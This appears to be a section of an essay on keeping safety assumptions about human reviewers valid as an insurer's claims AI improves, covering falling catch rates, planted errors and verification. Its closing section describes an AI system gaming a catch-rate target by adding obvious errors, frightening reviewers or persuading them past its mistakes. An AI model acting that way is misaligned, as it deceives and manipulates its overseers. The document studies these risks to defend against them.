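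## Rewriting an assumption about human reviewers so that it survives deployment

Suppose the insurance company decides that at most 0.1% of cases may go out wrong. It meets this limit exactly if its AI system gets 1% of cases wrong and its reviewers catch 90% of the errors. Improving the AI system would always help customers if reviewers still caught 90% of errors, but people who search for something rare miss it more often, so a better system may lower the catch rate.

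### When a better system lets more errors through

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the catch rate falls by 62.5 percentage points for each percentage point drop in the error rate, which is about as steep as the decline in the baggage-screening game.

If the AI system gets e% of cases wrong, where e is at most 1, reviewers miss a share 0.1 + 0.625(1 − e) of the errors. The percentage of all cases that go out wrong is then

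e × [0.1 + 0.625(1 − e)].

| AI error rate | Errors in 100,000 cases | Catch rate | Errors that get through (limit: 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 0.9% | 900 | 83.75% | 146 |
| 0.58% | 580 | 63.75% | 210 |
| 0.2% | 200 | 40% | 120 |
| 0.16% | 160 | 37.5% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 33.75% | 66 |

At an error rate of 0.2%, the system makes a fifth as many errors as before, but 0.12% of cases go out wrong and the company breaks its limit. This happens because reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as the system improves. The first reduction, from 1,000 errors to 900, by itself keeps only ten errors from reaching customers, because reviewers would have caught the other 90. But the catch rate also drops by 6.25 points, so reviewers miss another 56 of the remaining 900.

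The limit holds again once the error rate is 0.16% or lower. If the company assumes that reviewers catch nothing, the error rate has to be 0.1% or lower. Gradual improvement keeps a bank below its limit in Performative Risk Control, but it would take this company through the whole unsafe range.

### Five ways to write the assumption

The original assumption was that reviewers catch a fixed 90% of errors. One batch of test cases is enough to check this, but the result applies only to the error rate in that batch, so the assumption fails when the company improves its product and errors become rarer.

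A *response bound* limits the decline instead. Suppose the catch rate falls by at most k for each percentage point by which errors become rarer. The company meets its limit if

e × [0.1 + k(1 − e)] ≤ 0.1.

For e below 1, subtracting 0.1e from both sides and dividing by 1 − e leaves e ≤ 0.1/k. With k = 0.625, the highest safe error rate is 0.16%. If k were half as large, the limit would be 0.32%, and if k were 0.1 or less, every improvement would be safe. The company doesn't need to know the exact response, only a k that is large enough.

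The company could also limit its claim of a 90% catch rate to a stated period and scale, such as three months with an error rate close to 1% and at most 48 cases per reviewer a day. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest that AI systems in general run for a limited time and then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless they pass verification again. The insurer's safe mode might be a second reviewer for every case.

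The claim should also lapse when the AI system changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company may have no control over an outside supplier's updates to the model it uses, and proposes linking safety claims to live measurements. The period the claim covers has to be short compared with the time reviewers take to change. Within a single session, Anthropic's paid testers became less likely to refuse dangerous commands, so three months could be far too long.

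Another option is to require the system to keep the catch rate up, for example by planting known errors in the cases reviewers see. The company then assumes only that reviewers catch 90% of real errors as long as 1% of those cases contain an error, real or planted.

Finally, the company can choose not to rely on the reviewers at all. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, calls for this approach to human-AI interaction, in which the system should cause no harm "regardless of user behavior". The AI system's own error rate must then be at most 0.1%. If auditors can recognize every error, finding none in about 3,000 randomly chosen cases would support that claim with 95% confidence.

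This form still assumes that reviewers will not add errors by changing correct answers, and that claimants will not learn to submit claims that fool the system.

| Form | Highest error rate it allows | Main cost | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 1%, but reviewers may not stay at 90% | one test batch | count known errors that reviewers find |
| Response bound, k = 0.625 | 0.16% | a long experiment | compare catch rates at several error rates |
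| Stated period and scale | 1%, within the stated range | repeated tests and a fallback | test again before each period ends |
| Duty to keep the rate up | 1%, real and planted errors together | extra cases to review | count planted errors every day |
| No reliance | 0.1% | an AI system with a tenth of the errors | audit the AI system's own output |

In contract terms, a form is stronger if it assumes less about the reviewers. No reliance is the strongest form and the hardest to achieve, because the AI system has to meet the safety requirement without the reviewers' help. The response bound assumes less than the fixed rate but requires much more evidence.

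### Planting errors, as airports do

Most airports use *threat image projection*, software that adds pictures of bombs, guns or knives to X-ray images of real luggage. The screener learns immediately whether they found or missed the planted item. The TSA, the US airport security agency, says on its web page *Threat Image Projection* that the technique is meant to keep officers attentive and to evaluate each one's performance. Many countries require the technique, according to an earlier paper by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger.

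The insurer could do the same when its AI system reaches an error rate of 0.2%. Among 100,000 cases with 200 real errors, it would plant another 808, so that 1% of what reviewers see is wrong. If their catch rate returns to 90%, only 20 real errors get through instead of 120. The reviewers' workload rises by less than 1%. Because the insurer has a list of the planted errors, it can stop any that the reviewers miss.

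The catch rate may not recover, since most earlier attempts to counter the problem with planted targets had little success. But planted errors would also reveal that failure. With 808 of them, a measured rate of 90% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. If 20 reviewers shared the work, each would see about 40 planted errors, and the margin for each reviewer's rate would be about nine points.

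The measurement is valid only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested this with 83 professional screeners and 600 images from an airport's system. About one image in six looked artificial. Screeners were better at finding threats that lined up poorly with the other items, such as a bomb lying askew beside a neatly placed laptop. Threats that seemed to pass through a solid object were no easier to find.

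Riz à Porta and colleagues calculate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without the badly aligned images. An error of about one percentage point is acceptable. The airport could reduce it by planting fewer threats among loose items in trays, where 45% of the images looked artificial, compared with 7% for bags.

An insurer faces a harder problem, because it can copy only the kinds of error it already knows about. If a fifth of the real errors are of a kind that no reviewer notices, a measured catch rate of 90% would really be 72%. At an error rate of 0.2%, reviewers would then miss 56 errors in 100,000 cases. That is still within the limit, but the company would believe they had missed only 20.

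### Measuring how strongly reviewers respond

To estimate a response bound, the company has to change the error rate and observe how the reviewers respond. In a randomized rollout, it would give the improved system to some reviewers, chosen at random. In a staged rollout, all reviewers would eventually get the improved system, but in random order, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison group.

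Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a general measure of such influence. A firm's *performative power* is the largest average change in people's behavior that any of its available actions could cause:

P = sup over f of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

The sum covers N people. For each person u, z(u) is their behavior now, z_f(u) is their behavior if the firm takes action f, and dist measures the difference between the two. E is the expected value, and "sup" is the largest value across the possible actions. For the insurer, the actions are the versions of the AI system it might deploy, and the difference could be the change in a reviewer's catch rate. A response bound also specifies how the change grows with the size of the action.

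Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power for online search. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of their everyday searches. Over five months and about 57,000 searches, moving Google's top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced clicks by more than half. For searches that naturally came with advertisements or shopping boxes, moving the result down and adding more of these elements cut its clicks by 66%.

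The experiment didn't require Google's cooperation, because the extension simulated a change to the ranking. An insurer could similarly simulate an AI system it hasn't built yet. Experts would remove the real errors from a set of cases and plant known ones, at a rate of 1% for one group of reviewers and 0.2% for another.

But the insurer couldn't copy the search experiment's schedule. The extension used a new arrangement for every search, so it measured people's immediate reactions. Reviewers respond to how often they have seen errors over weeks, so each reviewer would have to stay at one error rate for a long time.

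That makes the test slow. To measure a catch rate of 40% to within five points, the company needs about 370 errors. At an error rate of 0.2%, reviewers would have to check roughly 184,000 cases to encounter that many, which would take sixty reviewers about 64 working days at 48 cases each per day. Planting more errors would not speed up the test, because it would raise the error rate above the 0.2% at which the company needs to measure the catch rate.

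If the result were 40%, plus or minus five points, the decline from 90% would be between 45 and 55 points over 0.8 percentage points. A careful company would use the 55-point decline, which makes k about 0.69 and lowers the highest safe error rate from 0.16% to 0.145%.

A withdrawal test can help explain the decline. The company would raise the error rate in the claims some reviewers see from 0.2% back to 1%. If their catch rate recovered within days, they had probably become less attentive or less ready to report an error. If it stayed low, they might have lost skill. The company could also have reviewers process claims without the AI system's answers, much as researchers compared the Polish doctors' unaided work before and after the doctors had used AI.

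### What a pilot can miss

Hardt and colleagues note that testing any one action gives a lower bound on performative power, since another action might have a larger effect. A lower bound suits an antitrust authority, which wants to show that a firm has at least a certain amount of power, but a safety argument needs an upper bound.

One way to put an upper limit on how much reviewers will change their behavior is to consider what they gain by changing it. In a model by Hardt and colleagues, people adapt to a firm's decisions only if the benefit is worth the effort. The firm's power to change their behavior is therefore at most a fixed multiple of how much more they value its service than the alternatives. Similarly, a reviewer who saves only a minute by skimming has little reason to skim. But the model covers only deliberate choices, and reviewers can become worse at finding rare errors without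 choosing to.

A short pilot also looks too favorable because the catch rate falls gradually. Suppose that it will eventually fall from 90% to 40%, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each month. After one month it is still 80%. A company that stopped the pilot then would calculate k = 0.10/0.8 = 0.125 and conclude that any error rate up to 0.8% was safe. At 0.8%, the catch rate would eventually settle at 77.5%, and reviewers would miss 180 errors in 100,000 cases.

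Trivedi and colleagues describe a slower and more worrying possibility in radiology, in which experienced doctors gradually lose skill and catch fewer of the errors that the AI system misses, while the system learns from their confirmations. A pilot with a fixed AI system would leave out that learning.

Groups can also influence each other, because reviewers in the same office talk. Hardt and colleagues' method for estimating power from the position of content on a page assumes that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another does. If reviewers in the comparison group hear that the new system is almost never wrong, their own catch rate might fall from 90% to 80%. The measured difference would then be 40 points instead of 50, which gives k = 0.5 and a highest safe error rate of 0.2%, but the company breaks its limit at that rate. Assigning whole offices to one system or the other would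 reduce this problem, but the company would need many offices.

Extrapolation is risky because the catch rate may not change linearly with the AI system's error rate. The line used here gives a catch rate above 100% when the error rate exceeds 1.16%, so it can't hold at high error rates. It could also fail at low ones. A reviewer who checks 48 cases a day meets an error about every 10 working days at an error rate of 0.2%, but only about every 42 at 0.05%, and might then stop looking for errors altogether. Trivedi and colleagues cite research on social thresholds beyond which behavior changes quickly, so a pilot with 60 reviewers also may not show what happens when a whole profession relies on the system.

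In this example, a wrong extrapolation can do only limited damage, because the worst case is that reviewers catch no errors. If the company deployed a system with an error rate of 0.16% and its reviewers stopped checking, 0.16% of cases would go out wrong. A company that can't accept that should aim for an error rate of 0.1%.

### World models that contain people

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term *guaranteed safe AI* for AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, relative to the world model. In an assume-guarantee contract, the assumptions would be in the world model.

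The definition requires the model to cover all the system's future effects that matter for safety, and to err on the side of caution where possible. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize that these effects include people's reactions. They note that an estimate of a self-driving car's safety might stop being valid if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars as they got used to them.

They also doubt that a model of human behavior can be both highly accurate and understandable. They propose modeling each person as a set of possible behaviors, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check the specification for all of them. For the insurer, the set might contain every catch rate from 0% to 100%. The verifier would then approve only AI systems with an error rate of at most 0.1%, which is the no-reliance form. A set that contains only rates from 90% upward would allow an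 error rate of 1%, but deployment could push the reviewers' catch rate below 90%. To express a response bound, the set has to grow as the AI system's error rate falls.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest accounting for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a system that is safe according to the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1% a day, this bound is 98% over 20 working days but only 78% over 250. The calculation supports short deployments, but a constant ε may be too optimistic while people are still adapting, because a model of the reviewers that is almost certainly right in the first week could be almost certainly wrong by the sixth month.

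Critics doubt that such models are possible. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies to a system of symbols, not to the world. He thinks strong guarantees would need precise models of human bodies and minds, because the most serious threats from AI involve people. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality.

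*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model needs to be true but not exact. A model that claims only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. This answers Dickson's demand for precision, since the no-reliance form needs no model of a reviewer's mind. It doesn't fully answer Hatfield-Dodds, because someone still has to show that people will stay within a set of behaviors narrow enough to be useful.

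The reply concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individuals' actions, unless something like the law of large numbers makes those actions predictable in total. Averaging helps with independent lapses, such as when one reviewer sleeps badly, but not when all the reviewers relax because the same system has become more reliable.

Both the original proposal and the reply recommend monitoring the system in use and switching to a backup if observations contradict the model. An insurer can't observe the real errors its reviewers miss, so such a monitor would need planted errors or a separate audit.

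The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds research on this approach. Ammann (2026) writes in the program's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The program now concentrates on tools for verification and on uses such as secure software and control systems for infrastructure. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit. Like other reviewers, these auditors may become less careful if the AI-written assumptions they check are nearly always right.

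### Meeting an assumption by manipulating people

The robot in the maze satisfied its specification by making an assumption about the other robot false. A system that can influence people could also make an assumption true, or appear true, in ways its designers would not want.

Suppose the insurer trains its AI system to keep the reviewers' catch rate at 90%. If the system makes 100 subtle errors that nobody notices, it could reach the target by adding 900 obvious ones that everyone catches. The assumption would be true, and the share of wrong cases would still be 0.1%, but the reviewers would only be catching errors that the system added to reach the target. The system could also frighten reviewers with exaggerated warnings.

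Persuasion is more dangerous when people's judgments are used to measure errors. If the company counts an answer as wrong only when a reviewer or auditor says so, a convincing explanation for a wrong answer lowers the measured error rate, even if nobody intends it to. Mitchell and colleagues warned that training on tired reviewers' approvals could favor such explanations. Auditors who never see the AI system's explanations would count errors more reliably.

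An implementable assumption is one that reviewers can satisfy whatever the system does. It offers no protection here because it doesn't limit how the system gets them to satisfy it.

Performative power, P, gives some idea of how much a system could gain by influencing people. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained on existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the lowest possible, where L bounds how quickly the loss changes with the data. If P is small, steering people can improve the model's measured accuracy only slightly. But a test that finds a small effect gives only a lower bound on P, so another form of influence might have a larger effect.

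Dalrymple and colleagues mention a stricter safeguard, a specification under which the AI system has no incentive to influence the outside world. That safeguard conflicts with giving the same system a duty to keep reviewers alert. The insurer could avoid the conflict by having a separate, simple program plant errors by fixed rules, and telling the reviewers that it does so.

Limiting what the AI system can communicate would also give it fewer ways to manipulate the reviewers. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes problems for which a verifier can prove both that a solution is correct and that it is the only one. The AI system can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Few insurance claims have a provably unique answer, but the company could still restrict the system to a decision and an amount, without any persuasive text.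 The reviewers might then find some errors harder to understand. They could also still become less careful, because the catch rate in the worked example falls as a result of wrong answers being so rare, and shorter answers wouldn't change that.
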